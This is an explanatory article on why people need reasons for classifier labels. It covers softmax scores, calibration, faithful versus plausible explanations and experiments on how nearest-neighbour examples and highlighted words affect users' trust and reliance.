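# Why users of automated classifiers need reasons for labels they do not understand

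## How automated classifiers assign labels and what a reason can consist of

An automated classifier is a program that assigns each input one or more labels from a fixed set. The input may be a photograph, a customs declaration, a hospital record, a social media post or a loan application. The set may contain only two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", or thousands of codes. The labels, together with the definitions and rules for when each one applies, form a classification scheme, which specialists usually write. The people whose goods, illnesses and posts the program classifies have often never read the scheme, and many of them receive a label without an explanation.

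A reason, or rationale, is whatever the system shows the user to account for a label. The research field that develops such reasons is called explainable AI (XAI). Much of it rests on the hope that people who see a reason will accept correct labels and notice wrong ones. In experiments, reasons have often not had this effect, partly because of how classifiers arrive at labels.

### From scores to a label

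A city might offer its residents a recycling app that labels photographed objects as paper, plastic or general waste. The app turns the pixels into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, using weights it learned from photographs with known labels. This produces one raw score per label. A pizza box, for example, might score 2.0 for general waste, 1.0 for paper and 0.1 for plastic.

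Most classifiers that must choose exactly one label convert the raw scores with a function called softmax. For raw scores s₁ to sₙ, the share of label j is

pⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

For the pizza box, the three exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1.1. They add up to 11.2, so the shares are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program then picks the label with the largest share, which *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes as the usual way to reach a prediction.

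Some inputs fit several labels, or none. A post can be both abusive and spam, for example. For such cases, Google's machine-learning course recommends a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, each with its own score between 0 and 1. The scores need not add up to 1 (in the course's fruit example they total 1.43). Someone has to set a threshold that turns each score into a yes or a no. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false positives, which are inputs given a label that doesn't apply to them.

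### Why a confidence score is not a reason

Many systems print the winning score beside the label, as in "general waste, 66%". The score measures only how far the program favours that label over the others on its list. It looks like a reason, but it refers to nothing in the photograph or the city's rules. Because softmax shares always add up to 1, even a photograph of a cat would get shares for paper, plastic and general waste.

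A classifier's score may also be a poor guide to whether its label is correct. A classifier is well calibrated if about 66% of the labels it gives with a score of 66% are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), drawing on a 2017 study, reports that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, with high-confidence predictions often wrong and low-confidence ones sometimes right.

People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed eight American chatbot users mock-ups of answers marked 85% or 30%. Some read the figure as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the proportion of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already "double-checked", so she did not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.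 Participants also wanted to know what the figure was based on, and some called percentages vague because they did not show this. The study was small and concerned chatbot answers, but the same ambiguity applies to any label shown with a percentage.

A bare number can still impress people. The 2021 paper *Explainability Pitfalls* describes a comparison of people with and without a background in AI who saw, among other things, the raw numbers behind an AI agent's actions. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and those without the background took their own failure to understand the numbers as a sign of intelligence in the agent.

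### Not knowing the scheme and not knowing the model

A resident who expected "paper" for her pizza box but got "general waste" may be puzzled for two reasons. She may not know the labeling scheme, meaning what the city counts as general waste and what it counts as paper. Or she may know the scheme well but not know why the model gave this particular box that label.

If the app outlines a dark patch on the lid, she knows what the program responded to, but not whether the city excludes greasy cardboard or how much grease is too much, so she cannot tell whether the label is right. If the app instead quotes the rule that cardboard soiled with food belongs in general waste, and her box is clean, she can see that the label is wrong. She still does not know what caused the error, perhaps a shadow or the printed picture of a pizza.

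*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this distinction. It defines f as the function that gives the true label of every input and g as the function that the model has learned, so the model errs wherever f and g differ. Most of the reasons that researchers study come from g alone. Such a reason can teach a person about g, but once she has seen the predicted label, it can teach her nothing more about f, or about whether the model has erred, unless she brings some intuition of her own about the task. The proof assumes that the predicted label is already the model's best guess, so nothing else one extracts from the model can improve on it.

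Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who reads no human language and watches a program sort articles by topic. When the program highlights "basketball", the alien learns that this string goes with the label "sports", but not what sports are. Real users nearly always have some intuitions, and Chen and colleagues see two ways reasons can work with them. A person may notice that the model used something irrelevant, or may learn a new connection from the model. Their theorem also allows for reasons that draw on the scheme itself, such as the rule about soiled cardboard, which comes from the city and not from g.

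In an accompanying experiment, 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000, given that person's age and education, a model's prediction and a mark on the feature that supposedly mattered more. For 106 of the participants, the researchers renamed the two features "A" and "B" so that they could not rely on common sense. These participants agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, against 54.32% among those who could read the feature names. The researchers had designed half of the predictions to contradict ordinary expectations about income, so the lower figure partly reflects people rejecting implausible labels. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, but it offers initial evidence that people mostly go along with labels they have no means of judging.

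People are sometimes in a position close to the alien's. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) used handwritten numerals in Kannada, a script of southern India, with English-speaking participants. The participants could see the numerals clearly but did not know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one.

### Five forms of reason

A rule citation identifies the part of the scheme that makes the label apply, such as the sentence on soiled cardboard. The user must still judge whether the rule fits the case.

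A highlight marks the parts of the input that counted towards the label, such as words in a text or a region of an image. The outline around the dark patch is an example of a highlight.

An example-based explanation shows similar inputs and their labels, such as three earlier photographs of stained boxes, all labelled general waste. The user must then work out which similarity matters.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the label. For example, without the patch, the label would have been "paper". This kind of explanation is most useful to someone who can make the change.

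Generated text is an explanation that a language model writes in ordinary sentences, such as "Grease spoils paper fibre, so this box cannot be recycled". It can refer to the rule, the patch or both, but there is no guarantee that either affected the label.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this missing guarantee faithfulness. A reason is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A reason can be one without the other. If the program reacted to the pizzeria's logo, the outlined grease stain is a plausible but unfaithful reason. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this combination as potentially the worst case when much depends on the label, for example when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying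 reason shows how the model reached it.

People cannot tell whether a reason is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the reason. Better results for users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its label is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights, which by design have nothing to do with how the model works. A test has to involve the model. For instance, one can delete the highlighted words and see whether the label changes, or scramble the model's weights and see whether the reason changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats the finding that a method whose output stays the same after such scrambling explains nothing about the model, and keeps Jacovi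 and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that it is largely irrelevant to someone deciding whether to accept a single label, and that a reason helps only as far as it lets the person check the label. In their example, a program that draws a path through a maze lets the user check it in seconds, while one that only states that a path exists leaves her to believe it or solve the maze herself. Fok and Weld judged that the reasons allowed such checking in five of 29 experimental settings from earlier studies. Those five were also the only settings in which reasons clearly helped people and program together outperform either alone.

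Their argument covers the decision on a single case and expressly sets aside other uses, such as debugging and auditing. Someone who wants a label corrected is in a different situation. If a counterfactual explanation leads an applicant to pay off a debt that played no part in her refusal, she has wasted her effort.

### Trust, reliance and a hundred labels

Trust is a user's belief that the system's labels are right, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the act of accepting the labels, and they measure it by behaviour. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, borrows two questions from earlier work that separate them: "Do you trust the machine's outputs?" and "Would you follow the machine's advice?" The answers can differ, since a clerk may have little trust in a system but have to use it anyway. Another user may think highly of a system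 only because it tends to agree with her. For this reason Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat questionnaires as a poor guide to appropriate reliance, which means accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones.

In a hypothetical example, a system labels 100 items and gets 80 right. A user who cannot check the labels accepts 60% of both the right and the wrong ones. If the system starts to give reasons that are merely persuasive, she accepts 90% of both. If the reasons are informative, she accepts 90% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones.

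| | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Wrong share of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Persuasive reason | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Informative reason | 72 | 4 | about 5% |

The persuasive reason raises the number of accepted labels from 60 to 90, but it also lets through 50% more errors. The informative reason gets only 76 labels accepted, so it would look worse to anyone who counted only acceptances, although more acceptance doesn't by itself show that a reason is better.

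*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects with signal detection theory, a standard tool from psychology. Let H be the share of right labels that the user accepts, F the share of wrong labels she accepts, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Her ability to tell right from wrong labels is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Her general readiness to accept labels is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a lower value means greater readiness. Without a reason, the user in the example has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.25. The persuasive reason lowers c to −1.28 and leaves d′ at 0. The informative reason raises d′ to about 2.1 and hardly changes c.

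Measurements on real people differ greatly from that last case. Berger and colleagues pooled over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When people first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. By the formulas above, this gives a d′ of only about 0.4. In 16 further conditions the AI also gave explanations, and the researchers found no clear overall pattern in either rate.

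Other experiments do show the persuasive pattern. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,626 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants across all conditions followed 81.6% of correct recommendations and overrode 35.1% of incorrect ones. Those who also saw a predicted outcome followed slightly more of the correct recommendations (83.8%) and overrode noticeably fewer of the incorrect ones (29.1%).

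Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly. They list example-based explanations and feature-based explanations, which include highlights, as having no effect on it. Making people think did help, for instance by requiring them to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. However, most participants were laypeople or crowd workers with little at stake, and a customs broker with a shipment waiting may well read a reason more closely.

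### Approving a label, receiving one, adopting the system

The table describes a user who can accept or reject a label, but many people who encounter a classifier's labels have no such choice. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine-learning system, and three positions matter most for the question of reasons.

An operator, such as a doctor given a suggested diagnosis or a clerk given a suggested code, must approve the label before it takes effect. She usually has the case in front of her and some knowledge of the scheme. She needs a way to check the label quickly, and Fok and Weld's argument fits her position best.

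The person being labeled encounters the label after it has been assigned, often without knowing the scheme or the model. For her, accepting a label means not contesting it. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), operators mostly ask what a system is doing, while people subject to its decisions ask why. *GFGE* (2026) adds that these people may ask what could change the outcome. That question matters only if there is recourse, a way to have the label corrected. Tomsett and colleagues point out that her interests can conflict with those of the people who run the system. For example, a loan applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender may fear that applicants who know how the score works will manipulate it.

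An institution deciding whether to adopt the system needs the figures in the table, measured on its own cases and with its own staff. A reason for a single label cannot settle that decision, and a demonstration with ten well-explained labels would make the persuasive system look as good as the informative one. The institution also decides what the other parties see.

One person may have more than one role. A driver who uses a route planner both operates it and is affected by the result. Tomsett and colleagues could not agree on who makes the decision when a doctor consults a diagnostic system, since the doctor is responsible for the advice and the patient has the final say on treatment.

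## An experiment with numerals that users could not read

Someone who does not know a classification scheme can still look closely at an item that a program has labelled, and Ford and Keane measured how much this helps. Their participants, 96 adult native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland, judged a neural network's labels for two sets of handwritten numerals. One set contained the digits they had known since childhood, and the other contained Kannada numerals, which they could not read. Each label came with an example-based explanation made up of three similar images from the network's training data. The same people judged both sets, so differences between their answers for the two sets come mostly from how well they knew the numerals.

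### The task

The familiar digits came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images that researchers often use to test classifiers, and the Kannada numerals came from a newer collection of the same kind. Ford and Keane trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, separately on each. It labelled about 96% of the images correctly in both cases, so they needed several runs to gather enough mistakes. They chose 21 items from each collection, 12 with right labels and nine with wrong ones. Wrong labels therefore made up 43% of what participants saw, compared with about 4% of the network's ordinary output. They also matched the two sets so that the Kannada images differed from the average image of their class about as much as the familiar ones did.

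Before each set, participants saw the average image of every numeral in it, with its name, and read a warning that people write the symbols in different ways. For each item, they then saw an image, the network's label and the three examples, and rated on a five-point scale whether the label was correct and how helpful the explanation was. After each set, they filled in questionnaires on trust and satisfaction. Some began with Kannada and others with the familiar digits, but the order made no difference to the results.

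### How the program finds its examples

The three examples are the image's nearest neighbours, the training images most similar to it by some numerical measure. Comparing pixels works poorly, since a seven written slightly further to the left may share few dark pixels with the original. A neural network gives a better measure, because its later layers turn an image into a list of features, each with a number for how strongly it is present.

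Not every feature matters for every label, however, so Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, weight the features before they compare images. Let xᵢ be the strength of feature i in the image, and wᵢ the weight connecting that feature to the label the network has chosen. The label's raw score is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, usually plus a constant, and each product wᵢxᵢ is one feature's contribution to the score. The program computes these contributions for the new image and for the training images, then selects the training images whose lists of contributions are closest to the new image's. This measure performed better than the other weightings Kenny and Keane tested.

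Suppose a network uses only two features, a loop and a tail, and labels an image "6" that has a strength of 0.9 for the loop and 0.2 for the tail. Training image A has strengths of 0.9 and 0.9, and training image B has 0.5 and 0.2. On these raw strengths B is closer to the new image, at a distance of 0.4 against 0.7 for A. If the weights for "6" are 2.0 for the loop and 0.1 for the tail, multiplying each strength by its weight gives contributions of 1.8 and 0.02 for the new image, 1.8 and 0.09 for A, and 1.0 and 0.02 for B. On these contributions A is closer, at 0.07 against 0.8 for B. The user sees A because it resembles the new image in the feature that produced the label. Real networks have far more features, and most of them have no obvious name.

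*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weighting finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the new image. Such examples can reveal where an error came from. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes a handwritten 6 that a network labelled "0". Its nearest neighbours were training images of zeros that looked very much like a cursive 6, so the seemingly absurd mistake followed from what the network had learned. Anyone who knows the digits can see from this explanation both that the label is wrong and how it came about.

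### Which errors people noticed

| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rating, right labels (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Correctness rating, wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples, right labels (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of examples, wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |
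| Time per item, right labels | 11.5 s | 13.3 s |
| Time per item, wrong labels | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |

The rating of 3.15 for wrong Kannada labels is just above the middle of the scale, so participants leaned slightly towards accepting them. To calculate the percentages, Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it. They seem to have left out ratings of 3, because their totals for right labels (1,144 for the familiar digits and 1,097 for Kannada) are below the 1,152 ratings that 96 people would give to 12 items. If so, participants accepted 57% of the wrong Kannada labels and 23% of the wrong familiar ones, among those they decided on. Their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, was about 3.4 for the familiar digits and about 1.1 for Kannada.

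The share of objections that are mistaken depends on how common errors are. At the network's usual accuracy, four of every 100 Kannada labels would be wrong. If the same rates held, a participant would object to about two of these and about ten of the correct ones, so most of her objections would be mistaken. With familiar digits, about nine in ten of her objections would be justified. People may well judge differently when errors are rare, but if most objections are mistaken, an institution might start to dismiss complaints from people who don't know its scheme, including the justified ones.

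Participants still called the examples helpful. They rated them slightly more helpful when the wrong label was on a Kannada numeral than when it was on a familiar one, although they missed more than half of the Kannada errors. Ford and Keane suspect that these ratings mostly reflect how easy the task feels, since people gave the highest ratings when they could easily confirm that the label was right.

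With the familiar digits, participants took about four seconds longer over a wrong label than over a right one. They spent just as long on the wrong Kannada labels but usually did not recognise the error. Participants saw nine errors in each set and noticed perhaps seven with the familiar digits and four with the Kannada ones, yet their trust and satisfaction scores did not differ significantly between the two sets.

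### Why similar images can mislead a novice

An English speaker knows that a handwritten 2 can have a small loop at the bottom and still be a 2, but that a closed upper loop makes it an 8. Without being given a rule, she learned how much each digit can vary before it becomes something else by seeing thousands of twos and eights.

For the Kannada numerals, she has one average image per class and three examples. Ford and Keane illustrate the difficulty with *mūru*, the Kannada three. They print its standard form beside three handwritten symbols, one of which is a different number that looks very similar. A reader who doesn't know Kannada can see that the symbols differ a little but, like the resident with the greasy pizza box, can't tell whether the difference matters.

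The way the program chooses examples makes this harder. It picks the members of the predicted class that most resemble the image, even when that class is wrong, so the user sees a resemblance whether or not the label is right. Someone who can read the script can still reject the match because of one stroke, while a novice has little besides the resemblance to go on. The examples do give some information about the scheme, since training images come with their true labels. But three members of one class, chosen because they resemble the image, show little about how much that class varies and nothing about where the next class begins.

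Ford and Keane similarly suggest that examples may help novices with variation within a class but not with differences between classes, and they recommend telling novices how much a class varies.

### With and without examples

All 96 participants saw explanations for every label, so the experiment measures the effect of familiarity but cannot show whether people would have caught more or fewer Kannada errors without the examples.

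*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) compared judgements made with and without examples, using familiar digits. Participants who saw examples still recognised wrong labels as wrong, but rated them as more correct than participants who saw none did. The examples had no such effect on right labels. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found the same effect in two similar experiments with 349 people. Perhaps seeing a cursive zero among the examples, for instance, makes a mistake look understandable. This does little harm among people who know the digits. It is unknown whether the examples also contributed to participants accepting 57% of wrong Kannada labels, because nobody in that experiment judged labels without examples.

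The experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!* also varied the number of errors. When more than 4% of the labels were wrong, people trusted the classifier less and found it less reasonable. This may partly explain why trust did not differ between the two scripts. Even someone who noticed only four errors among 21 Kannada labels had seen an error rate of 19%, far above 4%.

### Examples chosen to be typical

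Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, ran a follow-up with 98 new participants and only Kannada numerals. Half the labels were wrong. The program showed one group nearest neighbours as examples, as in the earlier experiment, and showed the other typical members of the class that the network had predicted.

To find typical members, the program first builds a prototype P for each class by taking the median value of every pixel across the training images. It then identifies the regions of the image that matter most for the class, using two existing techniques that cover up parts of an image and record how the network's output changes. Each region becomes a mask Mᵢ, which keeps the pixels inside the region and sets the rest to zero. For a training image N, the program computes

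L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and it shows the three images with the lowest L. This formula measures distance from the typical member of the class, whereas the older method measures distance from the image in question. The new examples were in fact further from the image than the nearest neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92 on average) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). If the label is wrong, the image now tends to look out of place beside its examples.

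Participants who saw typical examples rated wrong labels 2.49 for correctness, while those who saw nearest neighbours rated them 2.83. The two groups rated right labels almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). The group with typical examples judged 70% of all labels correctly, against 65%, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. The improvement is modest, but it supports the account of why nearest neighbours fail, because only the selection of examples differed and the group with typical examples caught more errors.

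Participants did not notice that they had received a better explanation, as ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. When the label was wrong, participants rated the typical examples slightly less helpful on average (3.11 against 3.27). An organisation that chose between the two kinds of examples by asking its users would have had no reason to prefer the one that worked better. Like the previous experiment, this one had no group without explanations. It also used clean, centred images of single numerals, for which a prototype is easy to compute.

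### Examples from rival classes

*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports a much more favourable result. The researchers asked 33 staff members of an American research laboratory to imagine they were assistant botanists and decide whether to follow a classifier that named the species of a leaf. Most people cannot name leaves without help, so the task resembles the Kannada one. The classifier was right 71% of the time. In some rounds participants saw only the leaf and the suggested species, and in others they also saw example leaves.

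These examples included leaves of other species. The program links each leaf to the training leaves most similar to it, follows the shortest paths outward from the new leaf, and keeps the paths that end at a different species. The user sees leaves of the suggested species, leaves of the closest alternatives, and some in between. If a leaf from an alternative species looks more like the new leaf, she has reason to doubt the suggestion.

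Yang and colleagues measured appropriate reliance, which they call appropriate trust, as the share of good decisions. Examples raised that share by about 0.84 standard deviations and reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by about one standard deviation. With photographs as examples, participants made good decisions almost all the time. Charts of the numerical features that the classifier used were closer to its actual workings, but they helped much less than photographs. People could compare leaves by eye but could do little with the shape of a chart whose features had no names.

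Two features of the design limit the comparison with Kannada. After every decision, the screen told participants whether the classifier had been right. Over 216 main trials with ten species, they could learn a good deal about which leaves belong together, which few people can do when they get a label in real life. Participants also got this feedback in the rounds without examples, so feedback alone does not account for the gain, but it may have taught them how to use the examples. The study's 16 "experts" were also experts in data analysis or machine learning, not botany. Participants' self-reported familiarity with leaves had no clear effect, so the study gives little indication of what botanical knowledge adds.

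*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* also reports a favourable result. In its experiment, 501 people used an image classifier to help them decide whether to pick mushrooms, and nearest-neighbour examples improved their decisions more than highlights or descriptions of learned concepts did. The effects varied by mushroom, and explanations seemed to work especially well when they gave people reason to doubt a wrong label. For many of the wrong Kannada labels, the neighbours looked convincing and so gave people no such reason.

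### Other reasons, and trust among novices

The difficulty also arises with reasons other than examples. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared giving no reason with giving one of four kinds of reason: nearest neighbours, counterfactual explanations, and two kinds that rank the features behind a prediction. In one task, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in a patch of forest. Neither group consisted of specialists, but 83% of the participants in a pilot study said that they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer, 32 times.

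The researchers tested whether reasons helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it only when trust was warranted. In the forest task, many of the reasons helped with none of these. In the reoffending task, showing how much each feature had contributed to the prediction helped with more of them, but counterfactual explanations did not seem to improve people's judgement of when to trust the model. This agrees with Ford and Keane's result, using a different kind of data and many more people. However, familiarity here meant only that people felt they knew the subject, and they may have been wrong. In contrast, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who could not solve a problem judged an AI's answer more accurately with written reasons than without.

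The experiments have produced conflicting results on trust. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 40 photographs of insects and spiders to 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. Only 47.5% of the system's labels were right. An entomologist had highlighted the parts of each animal that she would use to identify it. The novices overestimated the system's accuracy and trusted it more than the experienced participants did.

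Experienced participants who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Most of those who saw the errors first never recovered their trust, and one called the early misidentifications "too scandalous". The order made no difference to the novices, who missed too many errors for either pattern to develop. The highlights may have led the novices to miss more errors, because they marked sensible parts of the animal even when the label was wrong, but the experiment could not test this since every group had highlights. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices in machine learning also trusted a system more readily than experts and tended to rate its explanations more highly, although the difference in ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

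Ford and Keane found no such gap in trust, possibly because of how they measured it. Nourani and colleagues compared novices with people who knew the subject, whereas Ford and Keane tested the same people on numerals they could and could not read. All of these participants had read at the start that a single program had learned to classify written symbols. Someone who had just caught it mislabelling a 6 may have doubted it on the Kannada numerals too, even though she could not have spotted its errors there.

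## Text labels with and without highlighted words

In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) compared a text classifier that gave reasons with a version that gave none. They asked participants about their trust repeatedly during the task, whereas most trust experiments ask only once, at the end.

Fifteen postgraduate students and university staff used AutoCoder, a program that helps researchers sort the passages of an interview transcript into categories. Each participant first labelled three passages by hand. AutoCoder then labelled the rest, and the participant went through the transcript accepting or correcting its labels, which took 60 to 90 minutes in all. One group also saw a reason for each label, given as the words, word combinations and punctuation behind it. In response to occasional messages, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that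 they trusted the program to help with the remaining passages. They also said aloud what they were thinking.

Among participants who saw reasons, trust rose until about the middle of the task and then returned to its starting level. Among those who saw none, it started low and fell. "I just don't understand why it's making the decisions it's making," said one participant who saw no reasons. Those who saw reasons talked instead about how good the labels were, and one lost confidence when the program began to make more mistakes.

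The evidence for the two curves is weak. Holliday and colleagues plot them for only two people per group, whom they chose for having the most revealing comments but describe as representative. Across all 15 participants, reasons made no statistically significant difference to trust. The paper also doesn't report how many of AutoCoder's labels were right, so readers can't tell whose trust was better justified.

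### How a program finds the words

AutoCoder's reasons resemble highlights, a very common kind of reason for text labels. Some hospital coding programs mark evidence passages in a medical record, and some AI-writing detectors colour suspect sentences. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, is a widely used method for finding which words to highlight. It sends texts to the classifier and uses the scores that come back, so it needs no access to the classifier's internals.

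Suppose a moderation classifier gives the message "You absolute clown" a score of 0.90 for "offensive". LIME removes words from the message, has the classifier score each shortened version, and gives more weight to versions closer to the original.

| Version | Score for "offensive" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| You absolute clown | 0.90 | 1 |
| absolute clown | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| You clown | 0.80 | 0.5 |
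| You absolute | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| You | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| absolute | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| clown | 0.50 | 0.25 |

LIME then looks for a simple formula that imitates the classifier on these versions:

g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃.

Each z stands for one word and is 1 if the word is present and 0 if LIME has removed it. The program chooses the values of w that make the weighted sum of squared errors,

Σ π · (f − g)²,

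as small as possible, where f is the classifier's score for a version and π is the version's weight. For the table, the solution is −0.10 for the constant w₀, 0.20 for "You", 0.13 for "absolute" and 0.67 for "clown". These add up to 0.90 for the full message. For "clown" alone the formula gives 0.57, while the classifier gave 0.50, so the imitation is close but not exact. The interface would colour "clown" most strongly.

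A message of 15 words has more than 32,000 shortened versions, so LIME draws a random sample of them, and two runs can produce slightly different highlights. The result applies only to texts close to the original, so a word highlighted there, such as "clown", may hardly affect the score in a review of a circus. The formula gives each word a single number, so it can't represent two words that matter only in combination, as in "not bad".

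Some classifiers don't need this procedure. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, learns one weight per word and adds the weights up, so a program can read the highlights directly from the model.

### Good, middling and terrible classifiers

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested how much highlighted words matter compared with the quality of the labels. Participants imagined that they ran the social media account of a company with a teenage audience and had to find offensive tweets. They first labelled 15 tweets by hand. They then labelled the same 15 tweets, presented as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's label beside each, so the researchers could see who changed an answer after seeing the label. After exclusions, 286 participants remained across nine conditions.

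One classifier was right 97% of the time and another 76%. The third was right only 3% of the time because the researchers had trained it on data with the two labels swapped. Each classifier appeared with no highlights, faithful highlights or random highlights. Both kinds of highlighting coloured four words per tweet, and the tweets averaged 14 or 15 words. To check faithfulness, the researchers deleted everything except the coloured words and ran the classifier again. It gave the same label in at least 97% of cases with faithful highlights and in 72% to 77% with random ones.

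| Share of labels right | Highlights | Stated trust | Switched to a wrong label | Switched to a right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 6% | 26% |
| 97% | faithful | 2.7 | 36% | 32% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 17% | 19% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 11% | 33% |
| 76% | faithful | 2.6 | 12% | 27% |
| 76% | random | 2.2 | 13% | 19% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 9% | 33% |
| 3% | faithful | 1.9 | 7% | 17% |
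| 3% | random | 2.0 | 7% | 25% |

Stated trust is the average of a 19-item questionnaire. The last two columns show how often people gave up their own answer for the classifier's, as a share of the opportunities to do so.

Accuracy affected trust more than highlighting did. Participants trusted every version of the best classifier more than any version of the middling one, and every version of the middling one more than any version of the worst. The worst classifier always gave the opposite label to the best one, so anyone who noticed this could have reversed its answers and been right almost every time. Participants still rated it as much less predictable.

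Highlights lowered stated trust in the best classifier, even when they were faithful. Papenmeier and colleagues suspect that people expect a program to reason as they do and are disappointed when it highlights words chosen for their statistical value. With the middling classifier, random highlights lowered trust but faithful ones did not. People also went against that classifier most often when its highlights were random. In 19% of the possible cases, they changed a wrong answer to the right one even though the classifier's label was wrong, compared with 5% when there were no highlights.

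With the best classifier, people who saw faithful highlights said they trusted it less than people who saw none did, but they followed its wrong labels six times as often. They followed its right labels only a little more often, so the highlights mostly made them more willing to agree. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people think more carefully when answering a questionnaire than when accepting labels. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even an empty one.

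This result is fragile. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each condition had roughly 32 people, so the gap between 6% and 36% may reflect the choices of about ten participants. The middling classifier made three or four mistakes per person, which allows a firmer comparison, and with that classifier highlights made almost no difference to how often people followed wrong labels. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

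Evidence from other tasks makes the persuasive effect more believable. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that feature-based reasons, which include highlights, led people to rely too much on wrong predictions and left their decisions no better than without AI. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested how well people could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, which they find hard. Showing reasons without the predicted label improved their accuracy slightly, while showing the label improved it by about 21% in relative terms. Adding reasons to the label had much the same effect as telling people that the machine was very accurate.

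### Learning what would change the label

Someone whose text has received an unwelcome label may want to know how to reword it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn this from highlighted words, using models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some participants saw highlights during a training phase. In the test phase nobody did, and participants had to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence in its original label.

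When the model was BERT, a neural network for processing text, popular methods that highlight words one review at a time gave people no advantage over having no reasons. When it was a simple model with one fixed weight per word, participants who had seen the weights lowered its confidence further than those who had not. Arora and colleagues then trained such a model to imitate BERT, and showing participants its weights enabled them to manipulate BERT effectively too.

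A likely explanation is that a fixed weight applies to every review, whereas a highlight such as the one on "clown" shows how the model responded to a single text. A user would have to see and remember many highlighted texts to work out which words generally matter.

### Seeing a flaw without being able to fix it

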